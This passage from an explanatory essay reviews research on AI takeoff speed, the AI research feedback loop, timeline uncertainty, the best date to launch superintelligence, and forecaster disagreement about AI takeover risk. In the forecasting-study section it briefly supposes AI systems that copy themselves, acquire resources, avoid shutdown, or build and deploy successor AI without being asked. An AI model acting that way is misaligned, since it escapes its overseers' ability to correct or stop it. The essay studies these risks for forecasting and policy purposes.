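5. He calculates how long it takes to get from the weaker AI to AGI. In his simulations, AI's own contribution makes this period about 2.5 times shorter.

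Closing a 10,000-fold gap in effective compute would take almost six years if effective compute rose 5-fold each year, and two years if it rose 100-fold. Davidson ran the model many times with different inputs, then adjusted the results for what the model leaves out. His probabilities assume that AGI arrives by 2100.

| Takeoff lasts less than | If the median requirement for AGI is 10³⁶ operations | If it is about 10³¹ |
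|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 90% |

He warns that further evidence could easily change these figures a lot. They also depend on when he starts counting takeoff. If he starts when AI can automate 20% of AI research, he gives only a 30% chance of reaching 100% within three years, because he expects AI to begin automating AI research before it automates much of the economy.

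In the model, takeoff is faster if AGI is easier to build. The weaker AI has to lie somewhere between today's systems and AGI, so if AGI isn't far away, the gap between the weaker AI and AGI can't be very large. Davidson finds it hard to get a takeoff of more than ten years without assuming that AGI would need at least 10³⁸ operations, 100 times his median estimate.

The size of the gap is probably the most important unknown. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, which might correspond to only ten times as much training compute. If chimpanzees couldn't do even 20% of human work, the gap might be that small. But AI is much better at some tasks than others, so it might automate 20% of them long before it could do the rest. Davidson notes that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive work of 1700 without getting close to automating all of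 it.

Davidson thought it likely that nobody would be able to train AGI by around 2035. Someone who now expects AGI in the early 2030s probably has to assume that it needs less computing power than his median estimate, so the higher probabilities of fast takeoff in the right-hand column are probably closer to their view.

### Why AGI comes early matters

The model also has a result that seems to favour Altman. If the difficulty of AGI stays fixed, a slower takeoff brings AGI earlier, because weaker AI starts speeding up research sooner. When Davidson adjusts the model to make takeoff two years shorter, AGI arrives three years later.

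The two results are compatible because they hold different things fixed. Someone who learns that AGI needs less computing power than they thought should expect it sooner and expect a faster takeoff. But spending more to reach AGI sooner doesn't change how much computing power it needs, so it isn't evidence that takeoff will be fast.

Some kinds of spending might even make takeoff slower, as Altman hopes. In Davidson's analysis, a takeoff of less than a year depends heavily on developers quickly using a larger share of the world's chips for training. If they already use most of those chips when takeoff begins, they can't increase their share as much.

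| Why AGI comes earlier | Likely effect on takeoff |
|---|---|
| It needs less computing power than people thought | Faster |
| AGI is no easier, but weaker AI speeds up research sooner | Slower |
| Developers make fuller use of existing chips | Slower, if manufacturers don't respond by making many more |
| Developers buy many more chips | Unclear, because the new supply could also speed up takeoff |

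A forecaster can therefore expect early AGI to go with fast takeoff and still agree with Altman about using existing chips sooner. But Altman's argument gives no reassurance to forecasters whose timelines shortened because AGI looks easier to build. Kokotajlo's timelines, for example, shortened partly because he lowered his estimate of how capable an AI must be to automate coding. By Davidson's reasoning, such a change should usually lead a forecaster to expect a faster takeoff too.

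### How strong the software loop is in 2026

AI companies already use AI heavily in their own research. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that some observers see changes like this as the beginnings of a self-improvement loop, while others see something closer to replacing paper with spreadsheets. The share of work that AI does doesn't show which view is right, because AI could do most of the work without making progress much faster.

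Cunningham and colleagues ask whether better AI could keep accelerating progress even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*, and in their simplest estimate it happens if the following product is greater than 1:

> return to research × effect of better AI on research × effect of better algorithms on AI

They estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Making algorithms 1% more efficient adds about 0.065 points to the score. If each point made research about 15% more productive, that gain would make research about 1% more productive, which is just enough to keep progress going at the same rate. If each point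 raised productivity by more than 15%, progress would accelerate.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point.

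This suggests that the software loop wasn't yet self-sustaining, but an average over 16 points could hide a recent increase. If AI went from doubling productivity to quadrupling it over the last five points, the recent gain would be about 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

The return to research may also be higher than 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If these estimates measure the same thing, research would need to become only 8% to 13% more productive per point, and an actual gain of 9% would be close to the threshold or past it. Chan and colleagues calculate that if the return stayed that high after AI had fully automated AI research, and nothing else held progress back, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about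 a year and a half.

They think AI hasn't reached the threshold yet but is probably getting close. They cite the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues as their source, so their view is only weak support for that estimate.

Several things could still hold progress back. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Nobody knows whether these experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but if they do, the limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion. Training runs can take three months or more. AI might also improve only some of the necessary algorithms. For example, if two processes each use half of the computing power, cutting one's use to zero only doubles overall efficiency.

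The loop could also produce a narrow acceleration, which Cunningham and colleagues think is more likely in the near term. AI might rapidly get better at programming, mathematics and improving algorithms, where it can check its answers quickly, but improve much more slowly at work that requires judgement or physical experiments. Takeoff might then be fast when measured by AI research but slow by Cotra's measure of physical technology.

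AI companies could help find out what holds progress back. One cheap method that Cunningham and colleagues suggest is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both. If extra researchers would add little without more computing power, millions of AI systems doing research might not add much either, and governments could do more to slow a takeoff by limiting chips.

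## Calculations of where effort is worth most when timelines are uncertain

People choosing what to work on rarely know what kind of takeoff to prepare for or when it will begin. A researcher who thinks AGI could arrive next year or in 2045 has to plan one career around both possibilities. A few writers have tried to calculate where effort does the most good when the date is uncertain, and Bostrom has tried to calculate the best date for AGI to arrive.

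### Probability and leverage

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Its authors, who appear in the calculation as Mia and Will, argue that people should weigh the probability of each scenario by its *leverage*, the expected effect of their work if that scenario comes about:

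> Value of preparing for a scenario = probability of the scenario × leverage in it

In an invented example, multiplying probability by leverage gives 0.3 for a scenario with a 10% probability and a leverage of 3, and 0.25 for one with a 25% probability and a leverage of 1. The less likely scenario is therefore the better one to prepare for. Mia and Will estimate only part of the leverage and leave the probabilities to the reader.

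People often say that very short timelines have the most leverage, because few others are preparing for them and the risk of AI takeover is higher. Mia and Will accept both points but think they leave out how much a success would be worth. They separate two kinds of impact:

> Takeover impact = reduction in the probability of AI takeover × value of the future without takeover
>
> Trajectory impact = increase in the value of the future without takeover × probability of avoiding takeover

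Alignment research mostly has takeover impact, while work to stop a small group from using AI to seize a country mostly has trajectory impact. Each depends on the other problem going well, because preventing AI takeover achieves less if a dictator then controls the world, and preventing the dictatorship achieves nothing if AI takes over anyway.

### Multiplying out the value of the future

To compare takeover impact across the scenarios, Mia and Will estimate how good the future would be without a takeover. They assume that nearly all the value lies in futures close to the best possible, and that people reach one only if they avoid four kinds of failure:

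- Fewer than 20 people end up controlling almost all the world's resources.
- Another catastrophe, such as a great-power war or an engineered pandemic, ruins the future.
- Too few people with power have good enough values, meaning values that would lead to the right ones after careful reflection.
- People with good enough values fix them too early, adopt corrupted ones, or fail to reach workable compromises with people who want something else.

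Each probability below assumes that there is no AI takeover and that people have avoided the failures in the rows above it.

| Chance of avoiding | Mia, 2027 | Mia, 2035 | Mia, 2045 | Will, 2027 | Will, 2035 | Will, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Power without good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
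| Failures of reflection or compromise | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| **All four (the product)** | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

For Mia, the 2027 figure is 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 = 0.21, and the 2035 figure is 0.80 × 0.96 × 0.65 × 0.55 = 0.27. Dividing the second by the first gives a break-even ratio of 1.29. If a researcher could reduce the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the scenario where AI research is automated in 2035, they would need to be able to reduce it by more than 1.29 points in the 2027 scenario for that scenario to have more leverage. Will's figures give a ratio of 1.54.

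Forethought gives 0.14 as Mia's 2045 figure, but the factors listed multiply to about 0.157. Correcting this lowers the ratio of the 2035 figure to the 2045 figure from 1.93 to about 1.75. Mia's ranking still has 2035 first and 2045 last.

In the 2027 and 2035 scenarios, Mia thinks the future without takeover is worth four to five times as much as Will does, mainly because Will is much more pessimistic about values. They still give similar advice, because a factor that applies equally to every scenario cancels out of the ratio between scenarios. People can therefore have a large disagreement about how well things will go without having a reason to prepare for different dates.

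Disagreements about probability don't cancel. Someone who thinks the 2035 scenario is twice as likely as the 2027 one must double Mia's ratio, so work aimed at 2027 would have to reduce the risk by about 2.6 times as much as work aimed at 2035 to be equally worthwhile. Forecasters often differ by more than a factor of two about the near term, so these disagreements could easily matter more than anything in the table.

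### How much depends on takeoff speed and on China

Mia's first row comes from estimates of which country gains a decisive strategic advantage and what happens next. For 2027, Mia gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining one and, if it does, a 22% chance of a coup or something similar. Mia gives China a 10% chance and, if it gains one, a 50% chance of extreme concentration of power. The total risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%, which leaves the 76% in the table.

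If AGI arrives in 2035, the risk of an American coup falls to 10%, partly because Mia expects later takeoffs to be slower. But the chance that China gains the advantage rises to 30%, and to 50% if AGI arrives in 2045. On these estimates, the two effects of delay nearly cancel.

Mia's ratio between 2035 and 2027 is about 1.3, but it depends on her assumptions. It would fall to about 1.15 if the American coup risk in 2027 were 10% instead of 22%, as someone who expects a slow takeoff even on short timelines might think. It would instead rise to about 1.4 if each country's chance of gaining the advantage stayed the same from 2027 to 2035. These changes affect only the first row. Takeoff speed and China also influence the estimates in the third and fourth rows, so the full effect is probably larger.

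Those two rows account for most of the difference between 2027 and 2035, and they are the least certain. Mia describes the numbers in both as illegible guesses, and Will is particularly unsure about the last one. If Mia gave 2027 the same chances as 2035 in both rows, the ratio would be only 1.04. Lowering the 2027 coup risk to 10% as well would put 2027 ahead.

Mia and Will similarly warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made the future look best on short timelines. They initially expected it to look best on long ones, and changed their minds largely because they hadn't fully considered how much more influence China might have by then. They consider the method more important than the numbers, which seems right. The ratio of 1.29 is probably best read as not very different from 1.

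### Different advice for researchers and funders

If the future is worth about the same in the 2027 and 2035 scenarios, the impact of work on takeover risk differs between them mainly because a particular person can reduce the risk more in one than in the other. Forethought therefore gives different advice to different people.

Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should focus on shorter timelines. If AI research is automated in 2027, too few people will understand the problem and there will be no time to train more, so each person who does understand it could make an unusually large difference. They could plausibly reduce the risk by the extra 30% to 50% that the ratios require.

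Funders should plan for dates closer to 2035. Nobody could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on new projects by the end of 2027, but over a decade a funder could help start organisations and train researchers. If takeoff is slower, the funder might also be able to pay for large numbers of AIs that do human-level research while people can still control them. The funder's money can also grow in the meantime. If it doubled by 2035 and each dollar still bought the same reduction in risk, a dollar aimed at 2027 would have to buy about 2.6 times as much risk reduction to be worth spending. But other people will probably be spending more by 2035, so the best opportunities may be gone.

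For people trying to improve how the future goes if there is no takeover, Forethought tentatively recommends planning for dates around 2045. Mia and Will think humanity is more likely to avoid takeover if it has longer to prepare. They aren't sure whether people could do more to improve the future by then. Researchers would understand the problems better, but people worried about AI would probably have less influence over whoever was building it, especially if a government or China had taken the lead.

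The strength of that recommendation depends on how hard alignment is. Suppose the chance of takeover is 10% on short timelines and 5% on long ones. The chance of avoiding it then rises only from 90% to 95%, which is little reason to prefer either. If the chances of takeover are instead 80% and 60%, the chance of avoiding it doubles from 20% to 40%. So among people who want to prevent dictatorship, pessimists about alignment have a much stronger reason than optimists to aim that work at long timelines.

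Longer timelines might carry more risk of takeover in one respect. Current models learn from human writing and so pick up a detailed understanding of human values, which may make them easier to align than whatever replaces them. Mia and Will call this the most convincing counterargument, but still think the risk is probably lower on longer timelines.

Preparing for one scenario can also help with others. A research community formed to deal with AI in 2027 can keep working if AI doesn't arrive by then. But someone who wants sympathetic politicians in senior office by 2035 may need to support them in junior posts now, and can't make up for lost years later.

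### Ord's broad timelines

The philosopher Toby Ord focuses more on the probabilities that Mia and Will leave open. In *Broad Timelines* he argues that most people should spread their probability over a wide range of years rather than have short or long timelines. Well-informed people disagree about the date, and nobody has good grounds for being sure that they know better than equally capable forecasters. Many of those forecasters are also much less certain than their reputations suggest.

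Ord forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away, with a 10% chance on either side.

Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, but his distribution is also broad. According to Ord, Kokotajlo's median for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2030, with an 80% interval from 2027 to some time after 2050. His single most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then. Ord divides this distribution by American presidential term.

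| When such AI arrives | Kokotajlo's probability, as Ord reports it |
|---|---|
| Current term, ending January 2029 | 28% |
| Next term, ending January 2033 | 35% |
| Following term, ending January 2037 | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

An organisation that planned only for the next term, because it is the most likely, would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one. It would not have prepared for AI to arrive sooner, and would have passed up projects that are useful only if AI arrives later.

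Ord expects some government ministers to hear about this uncertainty and choose whichever date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as though it won't. He also thinks waiting for the uncertainty to go away is a mistake, because it probably won't until it is too late to act carefully.

He recommends hedging, which here means preparing for early AI more than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least ready if AI comes early. In Forethought's terms, he is saying that early scenarios have more leverage for the world as a whole. He wants governments, civil society and academics to hedge much more. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk may have moved from hedging to betting on early AI, though he admits it is hard to know what all of them are doing.

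Plans for late AI need to allow for a very different world. Nine years before Ord wrote, there were no large language models. Like Campos, he thinks that if AI comes later, new companies could be leading and China could be stronger. He adds that high unemployment might have changed what voters will accept. He would therefore put less effort into plans that depend on the people now running companies and governments, and be more careful about statements that could discredit the field if AI came late.

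### Projects that take years to pay off

Ord's main practical claim is that people worried about AI undervalue slow projects, such as founding a research field, finishing a doctorate or training students. For example, after *The Precipice*, his book on risks to humanity's survival, he thought he had no time to write another. A book takes about five years to have a real impact, from planning it to people reading it. But he gives transformative AI only about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so the book would keep 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

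The same calculation shows when timelines would change the decision. Suppose the alternative is a project whose benefits are immediate. On Ord's forecast, the book is the better choice if, when published in time, it would be worth at least 1.25 times as much as the alternative, because 1.25 × 80% = 1. Kokotajlo's median is about four years after Ord wrote, so on that forecast the book keeps at most about half its value and has to be worth at least about twice as much as the alternative. This comparison is rough because the two forecasts are for slightly different kinds of AI.

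If the book is worth 1.5 times as much as the alternative, Ord should write it but someone with Kokotajlo's timelines shouldn't. If it is worth three times as much, both should. Ord notes that people's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that when the best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it is still the best about half the time after accounting for the chance of early AI. If he is right, timelines determine a large share of career choices, though far from all.

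His figure of 80% assumes that a success is worth the same whenever AI arrives. If work matters more in early scenarios, the book loses more of its value. Suppose work matters three times as much if AI comes within five years as if it comes later. The early scenarios have 20% of the probability but 43% of the importance (0.6 out of 1.4), so the book keeps only 57% of its value. Ord accepts a similar point, saying that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, and that in some cases this is a stronger reason to do immediate work than the risk of finishing too late. For people trying to improve futures in which there is no takeover, Forethought's estimates imply that work matters more in later scenarios, so the book might lose less than 20%.

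Ord has seen slow projects succeed. In 2009, he and Will MacAskill started Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income. More than 10,000 people have since joined, and he thinks they have done thousands of times as much good as he could have done alone. Examples like this show how large the gains can be, but they are weak evidence of how often slow projects succeed, because people tend to remember the ones that did.

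### Bostrom's model of when to launch

Ord and Forethought treat the date as something to prepare for. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom considers which date would be best for people alive today. He compares the decision to timing risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, where operating too early and waiting are both dangerous.

He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, and people went on dying only at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds, they would live for about another 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching kills everyone, it increases life expectancy when

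> (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

In practice, people could also wait while researchers make AI safer. A year's wait is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than the chance that someone dies during the year and misses a launch that would have succeeded. A person with 40 years left has about a 2.5% chance of dying in a given year. Suppose safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year:

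- When the risk is 50%, waiting a year removes 5 percentage points of it. The cost is 2.5% × 50%, or 1.25 points, so it is better to wait.
- When the risk is 10%, waiting removes 1 point and costs 2.5% × 90%, or 2.25 points, so it is better to launch.

The two sides balance at a risk of about 19%. The starting risk determines how far risk must fall to reach that level. The rate of safety progress determines both how quickly risk falls and what that level is, since faster progress makes another year of waiting worth more.

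The waiting times below are from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the last column follows from the same assumptions.

| Risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% | Launch when risk falls to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never | 97% |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years | 69% |
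| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years | 1% |

The longest waits come when the starting risk is high and safety progress is slow but not negligible. If safety progress is very fast, people soon have little left to gain by waiting, and if it is very slow, most of them would die before AI became much safer.

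A large disagreement about risk can make little difference to the best launch date. If safety work halves the risk each year, someone who puts the initial risk at 50% should wait 3.9 years, and someone who puts it at 80% should wait only about eight months longer. Disagreement about the rate of safety progress can change the date much more. If two people both put the initial risk at 50%, the one who expects safety work to remove 1% of the risk each year should launch now, while the one who expects it to remove 10% should wait more than nine years. Both the initial risk and the rate of progress are aspects of alignment difficulty, but in this model the rate often matters more for the decision.

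Bostrom also tries different assumptions about what people value. With a starting risk of 50% and a tenth of the risk removed each year, caring less about the distant future (a discount rate of 3% a year) lengthens the wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, the wait falls to 6.7 years. If people also value each extra year less the longer they have already lived, it rises to 8.4 years. These changes are modest compared with the effect of safety progress.

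### Why the best pause may come late

In a more detailed version, Bostrom drops the assumption that safety progress is steady. He expects a burst of progress after AGI is built but before developers release it widely, because researchers could then study the real system and use it to help with the work. In his main example, progress runs at 70% a year for about the first four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the following five years and 2% after that.

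If AGI already existed and the risk was 20% or 50%, the best pause would be 1.3 years, until the two fastest periods were over. It would be under four months at a risk of 5% and 6.3 years at 80%. If AGI is five years away by default, and safety work removes only 5% of the risk each year until then, someone facing a risk of 20% or 50% should want to build AGI immediately and pause for 1.3 years before releasing it. At 80%, they should prefer to launch about two years after AGI would have arrived by default. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

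Bostrom's calculation supports Altman's view that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, but only because he assumes that safety progress speeds up sharply once AGI exists. If people can't reliably judge whether a very capable system is safe, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, the risk might seem to fall much faster than it does.

Bostrom also considers tests that give some information about how risky a system is. The best plan is then a rule for responding to the results, not a fixed launch date. In one of his examples, testing increases the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and reduces the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, and the risk rises from 15.4% to 16.9%, because developers can launch early when the results are good. Both plans are better than having no tests, though the gains are small, partly because he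 assumes weak tests that can identify a terrible system but can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

### Whose lives count

People who agree on every forecast in the model could still want different dates because, as Bostrom points out, those who are old or ill have more reason to hurry. Under his basic formula, if the starting risk is 50% and a tenth of it is removed each year, someone with 10 years left to live should want to wait about four months, and someone with 60 years left almost 13 years.

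Future generations make a larger difference, and Bostrom deliberately leaves them out. Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive should measure the risk of waiting a year by the chance that humanity dies out that year for some reason other than AI, not by the 2.5% of people who would die in an average year of waiting. If that chance is 0.1% (an invented figure), and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year, they should wait until the AI risk is below 1%. From a starting risk of 20%, that takes about 29 years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's table.

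Binder (2021) earlier weighed the risk from AI against other threats in a similar way in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he noted that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept even more risk. A company's leaders might therefore want to launch sooner than would be best for humanity, even if they agree with everyone else about the danger.

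Bostrom's paper concludes that high risks of catastrophe are often worth accepting for the sake of people alive now. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. But Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, and that finding the best date overall would require considering what he leaves out.

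He also warns that nobody can just choose the date. A pause could come too early, as Shulman feared, and one with an exemption for national security might move the work into secret military projects. He thinks the least risky pause is one in which the leading company uses up its lead to take extra precautions. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months, so the 1.3-year pause in his example would require the company's competitors to stop too.

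## Experiments and surveys on why forecasters disagree

Real estimates of the risk vary almost as widely as the starting values Bostrom could choose in his model, which ran from 5% to 99%. To learn why, researchers have to question the people who hold them. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, first tried this in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants included 80 superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate predictions, and 89 experts on the dangers in question, according to a summary by the institute and Rose Hadshar. The tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

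The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Some readers blamed the format, including Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, who suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about AI and had too little time to consider them alongside a dozen other topics.

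### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

Participants in the institute's next study had more time and only one topic. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration that ran in April and May 2023. In this kind of study, opponents try to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds.

The study had 22 participants. The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had stood out for their reasoning or willingness to collaborate. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the institute expected them to put the risk above 10%. It started its search for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

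The two groups argued on a private forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The sceptics did extra reading and questioned AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

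The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. An AI takeover that left many people alive and a large economy running would not count.

| | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
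| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this small convergence had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said the reason was how governments and the public were responding to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians were starting to take notice.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result either, since by the end each group could list most of the other's main arguments. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics left out one of the concerned group's arguments, that humanity will survive only if many things go right.

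People often don't change their minds in such projects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in an adversarial collaboration reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and the rest said it was complicated. The institute's participants mostly exchanged arguments and saw little new evidence, so they also had less reason to change their minds than scholars who run an experiment together.

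### How the study scored a crux

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. They also considered suggestions from *Conditional Trees*, a companion project for which McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters. Participants then spent about ten minutes on each of 33 of the most promising questions and about an hour on each of four. All but one of these questions would have an answer by 2030.

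For each question, participants gave the probability that the answer would be yes, and what they would then think the risk was. The researchers worked out the risk if the answer was no, using the rule that

> risk now = (chance of yes × risk if yes) + (chance of no × risk if no)

They then calculated two scores. The first, the value of information, measures how much of a person's uncertainty about the catastrophe they should expect a question's answer to remove, not how much it would improve their decisions. A question whose answer would settle whether the catastrophe happens scores 100%. If a person puts the risk at 25%, and sees a 20% chance of an answer that would lower it to about 6% and an 80% chance of one that would raise it to about 30%, the question scores roughly 5%.

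The second score measures how much two people should expect their disagreement to shrink or grow once they know the answer. The researchers calculated it for all 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant.

The best question on this measure was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The middle pair on this question were Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, who was concerned (the study uses invented names).

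| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A yes would widen the gap between them to 30.3 points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would, while a no would narrow it to 19.2. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two people's odds of a yes into a single figure of 22.2%. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than now. The study's own score, based on a logarithmic measure of disagreement, gives a reduction of 5.35%, which the researchers convert to 1.22 points.

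In percentage points, all of this narrowing comes from Blake thinking a yes is less likely than Yael does. If both put the chance of a yes at 31.5%, the expected gap would stay at 22.7 points, because each person's estimates after a yes and after a no must average out to their present one. If Yael accepted Blake's 15%, her estimate of the risk would fall to 21.1%, closing about 8% of the gap. Nearly all the rest of their disagreement is about what the finding would mean. If both knew that AI had these abilities, Yael would put the risk more than 100 times as high as Blake would.

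The same question would remove 23% of the disagreement between another pair, Flint and Riley, but for some pairs it would make no difference or increase the disagreement. The concerned participants disagreed about what a yes would mean. Some thought it would mean the danger was closer, while others would be reassured that evaluators had caught the problem in time.

### Which questions would change people's minds

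For each group, the highest-scoring question that resolves by 2030 was about whether people they trust would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster in 2030 would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. Learning the answer would remove 1.15% of the median sceptic's uncertainty. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Soares, would say their estimate of the risk had halved. That question scored 2.43% for the median concerned participant and zero for the median sceptic. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated a change of mind as a sign that convincing evidence had appeared, rather than as a reason to follow the crowd.

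Six questions had a median score of zero in both groups. They included whether the American economy would grow by at least 4% a year until 2030 and whether the United States would require tests of AI before release. For each participant's highest-scoring question, the median score was 5.3% in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics.

The present author sorted the questions in this table into timelines, takeoff speed and alignment difficulty. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't group them this way, and some questions could go under more than one heading. The middle columns give each group's median estimate of the risk if the answer is yes and if it is no. A positive figure in the last column means less expected disagreement for the middle pair, and a negative one means more.

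| | Question | Concerned: risk if yes / no | Sceptics: risk if yes / no | Change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | AI writes five published review articles and five top-ten apps by 2030 | 21% / 21% | 0.20% / 0.10% | 0 |
| Timelines | A robot assembles a complex model car from instructions by 2030 | 25% / 20% | 0.20% / 0.12% | +2.8% |
| Takeoff speed | AI, unasked, writes and deploys AI that is better at writing AI by 2030 | 30% / 21% | 0.21% / 0.10% | +1.6% |
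| Takeoff speed | AI in a major field becomes 100 times as efficient within a month by 2030 | 32% / 23% | 0.30% / 0.10% | +1.4% |
| Takeoff speed | The world economy grows by more than 15% in some year by 2070 | 26% / 20% | 0.50% / 0.10% | −5.3% |
| Timelines and alignment | METR finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 23% | 1.00% / 0.10% | +5.4% |
| Alignment difficulty | Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment by 2030 | 2% / 24% | 0.10% / 0.10% | −2.0% |
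| Alignment difficulty | Three of five alignment researchers halve their risk estimate by 2030 | 6% / 32% | 0.10% / 0.10% | −10.3% |
| Other | Two major powers are at war for at least a year by 2030 | 40% / 19% | 0.20% / 0.12% | +2.1% |
| Other | Superforecasters expect technology that could kill everyone by 2100 | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% | 0 |

The figures in a row come from different people, so they don't average out to one group's starting estimate. They still show that answers to the two timeline questions would change people's estimates very little. If AI reached either milestone by 2030, the median sceptic would still put the risk at only 0.2%. This result fits Cotra's impression that the date no longer separates people who worry from people who don't.

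The two alignment questions show the limits of the second score. A theoretical solution to alignment would lower the concerned group's median estimate to 2%, closing most of the gap with the sceptics. But both groups give such a solution only a 5% chance by 2030. If none appears, the concerned group would become slightly more worried and the sceptics' estimate wouldn't change, so the score is negative. A question can therefore have a low or negative score even when its subject matters to the groups' estimates. Most of the concerned group's estimate appears to depend on alignment being hard.

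The sceptics' median estimate, by contrast, is 0.10% with or without a solution to alignment, perhaps because they expect ordinary engineering to be good enough or think something else would prevent extinction. Convincing them that alignment is hard might therefore do little to raise their estimate. The question may also partly measure trust, because experts chosen by the concerned group would decide whether the solution counted.

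The scores for different questions can't be added, because nobody forecast combinations of answers. Ten weak cruxes that all reflect the same underlying change might explain little more than one of them does.

### How fast AI would change the world

Both groups expected AI to outperform people at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. The groups may have had different years in mind, but the sceptics didn't base their view on such AI being impossible or centuries away.

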